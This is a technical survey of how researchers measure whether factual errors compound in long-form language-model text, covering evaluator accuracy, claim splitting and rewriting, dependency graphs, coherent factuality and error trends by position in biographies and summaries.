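| FActScore | 69.97% | $0.021 | 0.67 minutes |
| SAFE | 84.48% | $0.493 | 28.70 minutes |
| BAFE | 89.31% | $0.067 | 7.17 minutes |

The annotators could use the whole internet, but FActScore was built to check claims against Wikipedia alone, which puts it at a disadvantage. Even BAFE got 84 labels wrong, nearly five per biography. When Zhao and colleagues later ran BAFE on biographies by GPT-4o, it marked only about 5% to 10% of the claims as unsupported. Unless BAFE is more accurate on GPT-4o's writing than it was in the validation, its mistakes are about as common as the errors it is meant to find.

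An evaluator can also get the average right while mislabelling many individual claims. Min and colleagues tested several evaluators on ChatGPT's biographies, whose true precision was 58.3%. One built on a small LLaMA model estimated 58.7%, while one built on ChatGPT estimated 65.1%. Yet the ChatGPT evaluator was better at identifying unsupported claims. Its F1, a score that falls when an evaluator misses unsupported claims or flags supported ones, was 80.2 out of 100, against 70.5 for the LLaMA evaluator. The LLaMA evaluator's two kinds of error happened to cancel out in the average. That is fine for ranking models, but the errors remain in the sequence of labels.

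The same caution applies to VeriFastScore, a faster evaluator that Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) trained on VeriScore's output. VeriScore needs about 60 calls to models and search engines for a 14-sentence answer. VeriFastScore searches for each sentence and then extracts and labels all the claims in one pass, which makes it 6.6 times faster. Its scores for twelve language models correlate at 0.94 with VeriScore's, but it gave only 66% of VeriScore's claims the same label. It gave about 18% the opposite label and missed 15%.

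*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared six evaluators on human-annotated answers. The six included FIRE, which keeps searching until it can label a claim, and the paper's own evaluator, EAVer, which groups related claims and searches only when it is unsure. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims.

| Evaluator | Macro-F1 | Unsupported claims passed as supported |
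|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 62.1 | 65.6% |
| VeriScore | 60.9 | 50.3% |
| FIRE | 69.3 | 48.1% |
| FActScore | 64.6 | 47.4% |
| VeriFastScore | 65.0 | 36.3% |
| EAVer | 74.1 | 35.9% |

Even the best of these failed to flag more than a third of the unsupported claims. Without search, Claude Opus 4.8 reached a macro-F1 of 72.2, higher than every evaluator in the table except EAVer.

A month later, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reported nearly the opposite fault in VeriScore, which often rejected supported claims. Two annotators labelled 300 claims by hand, half of which VeriScore had accepted. Where the annotators agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. If the agreed cases were also split evenly, it had accepted only 4% or 5% of the unsupported claims, compared with half in the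 test by Zheng and colleagues. The two tests used different texts and human labels, and it is hard to tell from them whether VeriScore is generally too strict or too lenient. Either bias would distort the recorded sequence of errors, by adding false ones if VeriScore is too strict or omitting real ones if it is too lenient.

People don't always agree either. Amatya and colleagues' two annotators gave the same label to 78% of the claims, with a κ of 0.50. In *NewsBench* (2026), experts checking claims in AI-written news reached only 0.39 on a similar scale, mostly because they differed over how strictly to apply the standard. One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a legitimacy problem, and it isn't obvious how many states' statements an expert should require as evidence. Agreement is much higher when the question is narrower. In *DEER* (2025), two people who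 only had to decide whether a cited source supported a claim reached a κ of 0.80.

### What "unsupported" includes

Song and colleagues had people use search results to label 320 claims. The results supported 176 claims, contradicted 9, and were inconclusive for the other 135. Because contradictions were so rare, VeriScore labels both contradicted and inconclusive claims "unsupported". Evidence contradicted only about 6% of the unsupported claims in this sample. A typical inconclusive claim was that Japanese people knew tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. Song and colleagues searched at length and found nothing for or against it.

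The number of true claims labelled unsupported depends on the evidence used to check them. Min and colleagues searched the wider web for 30 unsupported claims about little-known people and found support for 3. Amatya and colleagues found a much larger effect when they replaced web search with the subject's Wikipedia article, which lowered the measured precision of the same biographies by about 20 points. *FactAlign* (2024) had reported that switching SAFE from Google to Wikipedia made very little difference, with correlations of 0.93 for the number of supported claims and 0.82 for the number of unsupported ones. But it used a retriever to search Wikipedia instead of relying on one article, and two sets of counts can be highly correlated even if they differ by a constant amount.

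Gaps in the evidence can look like compounding when they fall on consecutive sentences. Suppose a biography spends six sentences on a childhood that no website describes. Those claims would be labelled as a long run of errors even if all of them were true.

Some claims are neither true nor false in any useful sense because they rest on an earlier error. The human annotators in the FActScore study had a separate label for these, "irrelevant", which also covered claims that had nothing to do with the subject. In one biography, ChatGPT or another model wrote that the singer Ylona Garcia had appeared in two television programmes for which the annotators found no support. The claims that each programme "is a TV show" then counted as irrelevant. The last four claims of that sentence can be coded in at least three ways:

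| Treatment of irrelevant claims | Labels | Errors directly after an error |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as errors | 1 1 1 1 | 3 |
| Leave them out | 1 1 | 1 |
| Judge them on their own | 1 0 1 0 | 0 |

The last row assumes that both programmes exist. Min and colleagues' published scores follow the first row, since ChatGPT's 58.3% can be reproduced only if irrelevant claims are counted in the total. Irrelevant claims made up about a tenth of the claims in ChatGPT's biographies and 14% in those of InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model. Nearly all of them depended on an earlier unsupported claim, so how they are coded could considerably change an estimate of compounding.

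### Sentences, claims or names?

The sentence is the simplest unit because its position is never in doubt. If a sentence counts as wrong whenever any claim in it is unsupported, the Torvald biography becomes 1 0 1 1 0, where 1 marks a wrong sentence. One of the three wrong sentences is directly followed by another, whereas none of the three errors in the series of claims is. Nine claims are far too few to estimate anything from, but a large set of answers requires the same choice between sentences and claims.

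Splitting sentences into claims creates the new problem of ordering them. The evaluators that work sentence by sentence keep the sentences in order, but within a sentence the order is simply the one in which the extracting model lists the claims. If it lists the year of Torvald's move before the city, the series changes to

0 1 | 0 0 | 1 | 1 0 | 0 0

and an error now directly follows another. Comparing only claims from different sentences would reduce this problem, though the last claim of one sentence and the first of the next would still depend on the listing.

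How finely the model splits an answer into claims also matters. He, Yen and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, prefer verifiable claims to the smallest possible ones, which often lack the context needed to check them. Very fine splitting also produces overlapping claims. Song and colleagues found that SAFE listed separately that Longwood House is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best, and that it is one of the best in the world. Splitting Torvald's move this way might give "She moved to Oslo", "She moved in 1971" and "She moved to Oslo in 1971", labelled 0 1 1, so that one wrong year counts as two errors in a row. VeriScore would probably keep only the last of these claims and record one error.

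The way an answer is split into claims can also vary between runs. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. An error's position in the list, and the claims next to it, can therefore change even when the text stays the same.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, have a model with web search mark names, dates, places and citations in the original text instead of rewriting it, so every label has an exact position. The model's labels matched a human's in 84% of 50 cases. In a separate test with planted errors, it caught 729 of 904 and wrongly flagged 15.8% of unchanged details. It too counts details with insufficient evidence as hallucinated. The method has a serious drawback for the Torvald biography because it covers dates such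 as "1971" but could easily miss "novelist", which is not a name, date, place or citation and is the error most likely to affect later sentences.

### One labelling mistake, many errors

Random labelling mistakes mostly add noise, but a single misunderstanding that affects a whole passage is worse. Suppose the Flaherty biography continues with three claims: "the film" came out in 1997, it starred Keanu Reeves, and Al Pacino was also in it. All three are true of *The Devil's Advocate*, but an evaluator that doesn't work out which film is meant, or picks another of Flaherty's films, may reject them all. The labels would then be 1 1 1, and two of the three apparent errors would directly follow another.

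Retrieving the wrong page can distort the labels even more. Some of the disagreements between Min and colleagues' annotators came from confusing two people with similar names, Carlos Alfonso and Carlos J. Alfonso. An evaluator that checks a whole biography against a namesake's article will reject nearly every specific claim in it, so the model would appear to be very inaccurate about that subject. EAVer reuses evidence across a group of claims to save searches, but a misleading summary of one search could lead to wrong labels for every claim in the group.

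Decontextualization can also copy a real error into later claims. For example, a biography might say "Agnes Torvald was a Norwegian novelist" when she wasn't a novelist. An evaluator that has read this might rewrite "She grew up in Bergen" as "The Norwegian novelist Agnes Torvald grew up in Bergen". VeriScore counts a claim as supported only if every part of it is, so the rewritten claim fails even if Torvald did grow up in Bergen. If the evaluator adds "novelist" each time, every later claim is labelled unsupported, and the first mistake appears to have a permanent effect that isn't in the biography.

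This problem can remain even in an intervention that compares answers with and without a planted error. Labelling mistakes unrelated to the planted error should occur about equally often in both versions, and so largely cancel out. But if the experiment changes "architect" to "novelist", the evaluator will copy "novelist" into its rewritten claims only in the altered version, so those mistakes won't cancel out. Amit and colleagues avoid such mistakes by using a deterministic ground truth, so they need no judge. For ordinary biographies, someone would have to check the rewritten claims for details that weren't in the original sentence.

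## How is the dependence of one sentence on another annotated?

The labels 0 1 | 0 0 | 1 | 0 1 | 0 0 show where the Torvald biography has errors, but not whether any of its claims relies on another. To record that, annotators have to mark dependencies between sentences. A sentence depends on an earlier one if a reader needs the earlier one to understand it, accept it as true or see why it follows.

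### Reference, presupposition and inference

The sentence "She died there at the age of 80" depends on earlier sentences through reference, because a reader needs them to know who "she" is and where "there" is. Definite descriptions such as "the city" or "the prize" create the same dependence.

A sentence presupposes an earlier claim when it takes that claim for granted. If "her" refers to Agnes Torvald, "Her second novel sold badly" assumes that Torvald wrote at least two novels. Linguists usually test for presupposition by negating the sentence, and "Her second novel did not sell badly" still assumes two novels. Replacing "her" with "Agnes Torvald's" makes the sentence clearer but doesn't remove the assumption.

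An inference is a claim derived from earlier claims. Agnes Torvald died in 2011, so if a model has written that she moved to Oslo in 1971, it might add, "Agnes Torvald died 40 years after moving to Oslo." A reader can understand and check this sentence without reading the earlier ones. It is false (the correct number is 37) because the model gave the wrong year for the move. But an inference from a false premise can also be true. "More than 30 years after moving to Oslo" follows from the same wrong year and is true.

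These relations differ from influence on the model. In the biography, the prize for fiction is the most likely effect of the word "novelist", yet sentence 3 refers back only through "she", and nobody could infer a prize from a profession. Annotating dependencies therefore shows which later sentences an error would affect logically, but the error can also affect the model's choice of words elsewhere.

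### An annotation of references

Guan, Dodge and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Hallucinate, but May Excel at Fact Verification*, annotated references by hand. They had GPT-3.5, two sizes of LLaMA and Google's FLAN-T5 write five-sentence paragraphs about subjects with a Wikipedia article. Three crowd workers checked each sentence against Wikipedia, with an inter-annotator agreement (κ) of 0.74. A sentence counts as non-factual here if Wikipedia contradicted it or the workers found no evidence for it.

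The researchers then asked whether each sentence refers to anything in the text before it. They called a sentence independent if it met any of three conditions:

- It is the first sentence of the paragraph.
- It has no noun or pronoun that refers specifically to something mentioned earlier.
- It has such a noun, but a reader can understand it without the earlier text.

The example given for the last condition is a paragraph that begins with Russian wine and ends by saying that "Russian wines" have won international awards. The last sentence is about the same thing as the first, but it names its subject in full. All other sentences count as dependent.

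Two graduates annotated the sentences and gave the same label to more than 90% of them. If about half the sentences are dependent, two people labelling at random would agree on about half, so 90% agreement corresponds to a κ of roughly 0.8. This is good agreement, as expected for a question mostly about grammar.

By these rules, sentences 2 to 5 of the Torvald biography are dependent because each begins with "She". If the model had written "Agnes Torvald won a national prize for fiction", that sentence would count as independent, even though the word "novelist" would be just as likely to have led to it. Presuppositions and inferences count as dependent only if they contain a word that refers back to an earlier sentence.

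Guan and colleagues report that 128 of 189 dependent sentences (68%) are non-factual, compared with 185 of 279 independent ones (66%), so referring back seems to make almost no difference to accuracy.

But these counts are probably wrong. They add up to 468 sentences, while the study's other tables cover 568. Both totals include 155 factual sentences, so the 100 missing sentences are all non-factual, which looks like a misprint in one of the two groups. If they belong to the dependent group, 228 of 289 dependent sentences (79%) are non-factual. If they belong to the independent group, 285 of 379 independent sentences (75%) are. In each case, the corrected group has a higher share of non-factual sentences than the other group.

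The study's test of ChatGPT as a fact-checker helps to decide between them. ChatGPT answered only yes or no. Let J be the share of factual sentences it accepted minus the share of non-factual sentences it accepted, π the share of sentences that are factual, and q the share it accepted overall. The correlation between its answers and the human labels is then

r = J × √(π(1 − π) / (q(1 − q))) ≥ 2J × √(π(1 − π))

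because q(1 − q) is never more than 1/4. For the dependent sentences, the published scores give J = 0.50 and r = 0.41. With 61 factual sentences out of 189, r could not be below 0.47. With 61 out of 289, the minimum is 0.41, which fits. (Guan and colleagues scored unusable answers as one half, which could shift these figures a little.) So the dependent sentences were probably less accurate than the independent ones, at 79% non-factual against 66%.

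Even this difference is weak evidence of compounding. 137 of the 279 independent sentences are the first in their paragraph, while every dependent sentence comes later. Anything else that makes later sentences worse, such as running out of well-known facts, would produce the same difference. The annotation also doesn't distinguish references to true sentences from references to false ones, and compounding through reference would cause extra errors only where the earlier sentence is false. Guan and colleagues compare labels after factual and non-factual text, but not separately for dependent sentences. A difference near zero would not have ruled out compounding either, since an earlier error can lead a model to write an unrelated false sentence.

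### What decontextualization hides

Most evaluators remove references before checking a claim. Guan and colleagues had ChatGPT replace each reference with the words it stands for, and found no mistakes in 20 examples. They then used FLAN-T5 as the fact-checker and measured how often it scored a factual sentence higher than a non-factual one. For dependent sentences, the rate was 81.0% with the sentence alone, 87.4% with the preceding text added, and 88.9% with the rewritten sentence instead.

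In the same test, FLAN-T5 ranked sentences correctly 91.6% of the time when everything before them was factual, but 84.1% when the preceding text contained an error. Rewriting raised both figures by less than two points. This is a problem for measuring compounding with automatic labels, because the labels are less reliable after an error, where the measurement depends on them most.

Rewriting a sentence can also remove an error it inherited from an earlier one. Suppose the biography says, "The novelist moved to Oslo in 1974," repeating an earlier mistake about Agnes Torvald's profession. If the evaluator rewrites this as "Agnes Torvald moved to Oslo in 1974," the claim is supported, and the labels don't show the repeated error.

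In other cases, rewriting causes one error to be counted twice. If sentence 4 had named Stockholm, a faithful rewriting of sentence 5 would be "Agnes Torvald died in Stockholm", which is false. The list would then contain two false claims about Stockholm, with no indication that the second is false only because of the first. An annotator could record this dependence by noting which earlier claim supplied each inserted word.

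*Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) addresses how much a rewritten claim should contain. A "molecular" fact must mean on its own what the original claim means in context. Of the wordings that do this, it should be the one that the most documents would support. For a claim about the athlete Jason Martin, "rugby player" is a better description than "former player for North Queensland Cowboys", because more pages about him will confirm it.

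Gunjal and Durrett measured how often rewriting adds too much by checking claims against evidence that left out the added details. They rewrote 812 claims from ChatGPT's answers with two prompts, one from SAFE and a simpler one. One claim was that an album came out in 2018, and the rewritten version added that the album was a compilation. A language model then wrote an article that confirmed the date but didn't mention a compilation. If a checker accepted the original claim and rejected the rewritten one, the added detail had changed the label. The researchers read these cases and excluded those in which the claim needed the detail to be clear. The remaining cases made up 1.7% of all claims with SAFE's prompt and 9.6% with the simpler one.

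In a biography of 40 claims, between one and four would have a label that could depend on a detail from elsewhere in the text. They would become false errors only if the detail was wrong or the evidence didn't mention it. But the detail is often the subject's profession. Gunjal and Durrett's method first uses a model's stored knowledge to check whether several people share the subject's name and, if so, picks a feature to tell them apart, such as profession, birth year or place. For the Torvald biography, it might well pick "novelist".

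Their method still did best in a small comparison of 25 claims about people who share a name, which the researchers sorted by hand.

| Rewriting method | Right amount of context | Too much | Still ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 16% | 56% | 28% |
| SAFE's prompt | 24% | 0% | 76% |
| Molecular facts | 52% | 24% | 24% |

SAFE's prompt never added too much to a claim, but it usually left unclear who the claim was about. An evaluator using it would spread fewer errors from one claim to the next but would more often check a claim against information about a different person with the same name.

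*DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) gives the checker both the short claim and its rewritten version, with instructions to judge only the short claim and use the longer one as background. The checker could then accept that Torvald grew up in Bergen even if the background wrongly described her as a novelist. It should still reject "She died there" if the background gives the place as Stockholm and she died elsewhere, because the place is part of the claim.

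The choice of procedure greatly affects the scores. Wanner and colleagues applied several procedures to the same biographies by 12 language models. Average precision under FActScore was 33.0% for the short claims and 46.0% for the rewritten ones. It was 46.4% when the checker had both versions, and rose to 61.5% when the sentences were rewritten before being split.

Repetition can cause part of such an increase. If an evaluator inserts "an American filmmaker" into two sentences about Quentin Tarantino and then splits them into claims, it will check this fact twice. Wanner and colleagues therefore repeated the scoring with a filter that keeps only distinct, informative claims. The score for rewritten claims fell from 46.0% to 43.5%, compared with 32.3% for short claims, so repetition explains only a small part of the gap.

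### Dependency graphs

A dependency graph keeps the information that rewriting discards. Each claim is a node, and an arrow leads from each claim to every claim it rests on. Suppose another biography of Torvald makes these five claims:

- A: Torvald was born in 1931.
- B: She moved to Oslo in 1971.
- C: She turned 40 in the year she moved.
- D: She died in 2011.
- E: She died more than 30 years after moving.

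C depends on A and B, and E depends on B and D, so the graph has four arrows: C → A, C → B, E → B and E → D. The model's only mistake is the year in B, which should be 1974. Torvald therefore turned 43, not 40, in the year she moved, and died 37 years later.

Factual precision does not account for dependencies between claims. A stricter rule counts a claim only if it and everything it depends on, directly or indirectly, are supported. Annotators can also judge whether a claim would be true if everything it depends on were true.

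| Claim | Checked alone | Strict rule | If what it rests on were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| B | Error | Error | Error |
| C | Error | Error | Counts |
| D | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| E | Counts | Error | Counts |
| Score | 3/5 = 60% | 2/5 = 40% | 4/5 = 80% |

One wrong year counts as two errors, three errors or one, depending on the rule. Only claim E counts differently under ordinary precision and the strict rule, because it is true but the biography gives a bad reason for it.

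The strict rule is useful for deciding which claims a reader can rely on, but it measures compounding poorly. It marks E as an error because B is one, so errors would appear to follow from errors even in a text whose later claims were all true. Checking each claim alone counts all the false statements in the text, including those the model derived correctly from a false premise. The conditional question excludes these derived errors. If errors are still more common after an earlier error, the model is making new mistakes, as it would if a bad prefix made everything after it less reliable.

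### Coherent factuality

Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) turned the strict rule into a formal definition in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*. A sequence of claims y₁, …, yₙ is coherently factual if each claim yᵢ is deducible from the question, the earlier claims and an accepted body of knowledge. They deliberately leave "deducible" undefined, because a step obvious to a mathematician may not be obvious to a schoolchild. The accepted knowledge also depends on the question. For example, a solution may normally assume that √2 is irrational, but not when the task is to prove it.

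One of their examples is a model's solution to a problem about points on a straight line. The model correctly finds p = 8, but then solves −3/2 = (q + 5)/11 incorrectly, writing q = −16.5 instead of −21.5. Its last step is p + q = 8 + (−16.5) = −8.5. The addition is correct, but the answer is wrong because it uses the wrong value of q, just as claim C correctly follows from a wrong year.

An earlier method by Mohri and Hashimoto tried to remove doubtful claims from such answers one at a time. In this solution it also deleted an equation that the next step uses, so that step no longer made sense. Rubin-Toles and colleagues prevent this by using a graph. They have GPT-4o list which claims each claim depends on, and they remove a claim whenever anything it rests on is gone. (Their arrows run from premise to conclusion, but the graph is otherwise the same.)

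They use conformal prediction, a statistical technique that sets a threshold using examples people have already checked, to decide how much to remove. GPT-4 writes five alternative answers to each problem, and claims that appear in fewer of them count as riskier. The method drops claims above a given risk limit, along with everything that depends on them. The researchers find the limit at which each checked answer first fails the definition, and use these values to set the limit for new answers.

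If α is the failure rate the user will accept and n is the number of checked examples, the probability that a new filtered answer is coherently factual is at least 1 − α. If the graphs are good enough and every unfiltered answer contains an error, this probability is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). The lower bound holds even if the graphs are bad, and requires only that the new problems come from the same source as the checked ones.

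On competition math problems, the method kept close to 80% of the claims at 90% coherent factuality, and nearly 90% of them at 85%. Treating every claim as dependent on all the claims before it usually kept fewer claims, so the graphs evidently contained useful information about which steps matter. Half of the graphs with any false claims had an arrow between two false claims. This gives some idea of how often errors in mathematical solutions are logically connected, though it doesn't show that one false claim caused the other.

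The method failed on biographies. When Rubin-Toles and colleagues tried to build graphs for the answers from the FActScore study, they got "nonsensical" results with cycles, in which a claim depends on itself. They explain that such answers have no inherent directed structure. That seems right for deduction, since nobody could deduce Torvald's prize from her childhood. But reference and presupposition have a direction even in a biography. Prompting for those relations separately might work better, though this failure is a reason to check the resulting graphs before trusting them.

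Later studies have kept to reasoning tasks. *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (2026) reuses the procedure and has a model fill in a table with a row and a column for each claim. The prompt in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) defines dependence more narrowly, counting a step as dependent on another only if it uses that step's conclusion as a premise. The model must also give its confidence in each link and leave out links below 0.3. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (Mo, Tan and Zhang, 2026) applies the idea to science problems and reports a κ above 0.7 between its automatic judgements of deducibility and experts' judgements.

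### The Long-form Hallucination Dataset

*Hallucination Detection in Long-Form Text Generated by LLMs* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides dependency graphs for encyclopedic text, but the links in them mean something different. Its dataset contains 300 passages, each about a different subject, with an average length of 644 tokens. DeepSeek-V3.2 generated them from a prompt for dense, continuous text whose facts build on one another over long stretches.

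Three annotators, chosen from ten candidates, labelled the sentences. To qualify, they had to reach more than 80% agreement with expert labels on ten long texts. They first checked the sentences against a set of references prepared in advance and marked those they couldn't settle. They then searched the web for the marked sentences, using only reliable sources from the first page of results. Inter-annotator agreement was 0.75 (Fleiss' κ), and the annotators resolved disagreements by discussion. A passage counts as hallucinated if it contains at least one hallucinated sentence.

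People labelled only whether the text was true. A program links the facts by building what Li and colleagues call a hyper-relational knowledge graph. An ordinary knowledge graph stores facts as triples, such as (Torvald, moved to, Oslo). A hyper-relational one adds qualifiers, such as "year: 1971". In their graph, each fact is a node connected to the people, places and qualifiers it mentions. Torvald's move to Oslo and her death there would be linked because both facts involve her and the city.

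A link in the graph shows that two facts share something, but not whether one depends on the other or in which direction. The length of a dependency is the number of steps in the graph between a hallucinated fact and the facts relevant to it, so a "long" dependency may span only a short distance in the text. Conversely, the first and last sentences of a biography are close together in the graph if both are about Torvald.

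Li and colleagues' detector, HRKG-HD, has the model write five more passages on the same subject and looks for facts that differ between them. If a fact has no counterpart in the other passages, the detector checks it by questioning a language model. The table compares the detector's accuracy with that of the best of seven other methods.

| Steps to the relevant facts | Share of hallucinations | HRKG-HD | Best other method |
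|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 60% | 79.4% | 69.4% |
| 1 or 2 | 28% | 69.0% | 67.9% |
| 0 | 12% | 63.9% | 63.9% |

In older collections of model-written articles, 17% to 19% of hallucinations were three or more steps away. Asking only for longer texts raised the share to 24%, so the high share in the new dataset comes largely from asking for connected facts.

The detector's overall accuracy was 74.3% for sentences and 68.0% for passages, the best of the methods tested on this dataset. But the detector is less impressive than its lead over the other methods suggests, because Li and colleagues also report that 91% of the sentences are non-factual, and a program that called every sentence hallucinated would be right that often.

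The imbalance also makes the dataset hard to use for measuring compounding. Estimating a relative risk requires many sentences that follow a correct one, but few do because only 9% of the sentences are correct. Those that do probably come disproportionately from passages on well-known subjects, where the error rate was lower (85%, compared with 98% for the most obscure).

### Tracing a later error to an earlier one

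In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) come closer to marking which error led to which. They studied research agents, programs that repeatedly plan, search the web and summarize what they find before writing a report. They tested six agents, including Google's and OpenAI's, on DeepHalluBench, a benchmark of 100 tasks they selected or altered to provoke hallucinations.

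In one method, an arrow runs from an earlier false claim to a later one if a language model trained to recognize entailment classifies the later claim as following from the earlier one. An arrow also runs from a false claim to any planned action that depends on it, such as a search for reviews of a book that doesn't exist. Following the arrows back leads to the error at the start of each chain. For the Google and OpenAI agents, more than 57% of these source errors came in the first third of the work.

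This doesn't necessarily make early errors more harmful. An early claim has more text after it than a late one, so it has more chances to be matched with something that follows from it. Actions built on false claims were also rare, making up 0.2% to 1.8% of all actions in the five agents whose plans were visible. Zhan and colleagues checked their evaluator on 20 further runs, containing about 8,800 claims, actions and parts of questions. Two annotators labelled these with an agreement of κ = 0.83, but the researchers then used the labels to improve the evaluator, so this was not an independent test of the final version.

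Entailment is also only a rough guide to whether one error caused another. A false claim entails its own repetition, so if an agent states the same error in its notes and its report, the error would appear to have spread from the notes to the report, even if the agent copied it both times from the same bad web page. An error can also influence a later one without entailing it. In the Torvald biography, an annotator using this method would draw an arrow from "novelist" to "she wrote novels", but not to the prize for fiction.

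## Are later sentences less accurate than earlier ones?

If early errors lead to later ones, errors should become more common towards the end of an answer. This is easy to test with labelled claims in their original order and doesn't require a dependency graph. Most studies that have looked for such a rise have found one. But a model may also start with the claims it is most likely to get right, or follow its source less closely as the answer gets longer. Either would make later sentences less accurate even if early errors had no effect on later ones.

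### Plotting errors by position

Answers differ in length, so researchers usually convert each claim's position into a fraction of the answer. Claim 5 of 10 and claim 30 of 60 are then both at the halfway point. Researchers then divide the answers into equal parts, such as fifths, and calculate the error rate in each part. In the Torvald biography, the second, fifth and seventh of the nine claims are wrong, so each third contains one error and the error rate is the same in all three.

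Plotting errors by claim number can be misleading, because short answers have no late claims. Suppose half the answers are about obscure people and have 10 claims each, with 30% wrong throughout. The other half are about famous people and have 20 claims each, with 10% wrong throughout. The error rate is then 20% for the first ten claims and 10% for the next ten, so answers seem to become more accurate as they go on, even though the error rate within each group is constant.

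Relative positions avoid this problem but blur sudden changes. If a model always became less accurate after its fifth claim, the drop would come halfway through a 10-claim answer but a twelfth of the way through a 60-claim one. A plot that combined the two would show a gradual decline.

A flat plot doesn't rule out compounding, either. In the earlier example where an error triples the risk for the next sentence only, the overall error rate rises from 5% to 5.55% by the third sentence and then hardly changes. In real data, this rise would be indistinguishable from a flat line.

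### Early results and exceptions

In 2023, Min and colleagues found that accuracy declined later in generated biographies. The decline affected even PerplexityAI, which searches the web before it answers, so access to the right information did not prevent it. Part of the decline may come from counting irrelevant claims as errors, because some claims are irrelevant only when an earlier claim is unsupported, and these cannot appear at the start of a biography.

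Guan and colleagues found a similar trend in five-sentence paragraphs the same year. The share of sentences for which their annotators found no evidence rose from the start of the paragraph to the end. They suggest that error accumulation may be the cause. But "no evidence" is the label that depends most on what Wikipedia covers, and a fifth sentence may just be about a detail too minor for an encyclopedia.

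Not every study finds a decline. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) sorts answers by length before comparing positions and reports no systematic increase in hallucinations towards the end. However, its plots cover only answers of up to 12 claims, so they would not show a decline that begins later. By comparison, the ChatGPT biographies in the study by Min and colleagues averaged about 35 claims.

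Contradictions in fiction aren't concentrated at the end either. *Lost in Stories* (2026) records where long stories by eight models establish a fact and where they later contradict it. On average, the fact appears 15% to 30% of the way through and the contradiction 40% to 60%. A contradiction has to come after the fact it contradicts, so it should be compared with the later of two randomly chosen points in a text. That point would fall, on average, two thirds of the way through, so these contradictions come slightly earlier than expected by chance.

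### Long summaries

Summaries are a useful test because the source text contains all the facts the model needs. If accuracy still falls towards the end of a summary, a lack of stored knowledge can't be the reason.

In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) had four models summarize documents of about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. For each document, they requested a short summary of 100 to 200 words and a long one of up to 30% of the document's length. The models often fell short of the longer target. For 7,000-token documents, the target was 1,400 to 1,750 words, but the long summaries averaged 751 to 925, depending on the model. The researchers also discarded summaries that repeated sentences or whole paragraphs, so the results leave out some of the worst failures.

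To score the rest, they split each summary into claims and used a language model trained to recognize entailment to estimate how well each piece of the source document supported each claim. They gave each claim its highest score, then divided each summary into fifths and averaged the scores in each. To measure late decline, they subtracted the last fifth's average from the average of the first four and called the difference, in percentage points, "sensitivity".

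The table averages their results for long summaries of Wikipedia articles over the eight document lengths.

| Model | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 8.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.7 |

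(The paper's main text prints the GPT-4o mini scores as Llama's, but its appendix twice gives Llama the scores in the first row.)

The first three models have similar sensitivities, but their curves differ. GPT-4o mini gets worse from one fifth to the next, as it might if errors compounded. Llama stays level for four fifths and then drops, which suggests that the ending differs in some way. Summaries often end with a general statement that draws on the whole document. Such a statement may score low even when it is justified, because no single piece of the source supports all of it.

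The gap between the ending and the rest of the summary doesn't consistently grow with length, as it should if errors kept compounding. The long summaries were roughly three to five times as long as the short ones. Their decline was larger for Llama and Qwen, whose average sensitivities in short summaries were 6.6 and 5.3, but smaller for GPT-4o mini and Mistral, which averaged 9.7 and 4.8 in short summaries. Yang and colleagues describe the problem as more severe in long summaries because the scores at the end fall lower, dropping below 0.6 around the 45th sentence for the longest documents.

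The study tested two explanations for the decline. One is that summaries naturally move from the main points to less important ones, where mistakes are more likely. To test this, the researchers also scored human-written summaries of news articles. Those scores dipped in the middle and then recovered, while scores for Llama's summaries of the same articles fell below 0.6 in the last part. So the decline isn't inevitable in a summary, though people may also choose different content to end on than Llama does.

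The other explanation involves attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. When Llama wrote the last sentence of a summary, the attention weights were nearly four times as high as they were for the first and middle sentences. For Mistral, which showed almost no decline, the weights were about the same for all three sentences. Yang and colleagues infer that most models rely more and more on their own text and less on the source.

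Errors could compound if a model consults its own summary instead of the document, because it would repeat whatever the summary got wrong. But relying on the summary does little harm if the summary is right, and two models are too few to show that attention causes the decline. Mistral's results also fit this explanation less well for short summaries, whose last fifth scored lowest at seven of the eight document lengths.

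Summarizing the document in chunks of 2,048 tokens and then merging the partial summaries reduced Llama's sensitivity from 10.3 to 2.0 on 7,000-token documents. This is consistent with long stretches of the model's own text causing the decline, but chunking also gives the model a shorter source to keep track of. Another method, AdaCAD, had a higher sensitivity of 15.8 because it raised the scores of the first four fifths of the summary and left the last fifth at 0.64. Sensitivity measures only the gap between them, so it can increase when a summary gets better.

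### The semantic drift score

A smooth decline in accuracy averaged over many answers could mean that every answer gets slowly worse, or that each one goes wrong suddenly but at a different point. In *Know When To Stop*, Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024) therefore looked for a turning point in each biography, before which most claims are right and after which most are wrong.

Suppose a biography has N claims and someone splits it after claim k. The split is good if the claims before it are mostly supported and the claims after it mostly unsupported. The semantic drift score is the average of these two proportions at the best split:

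SD = max over k of ½ × (supported claims among the first k / k + unsupported claims among the other N − k / (N − k))

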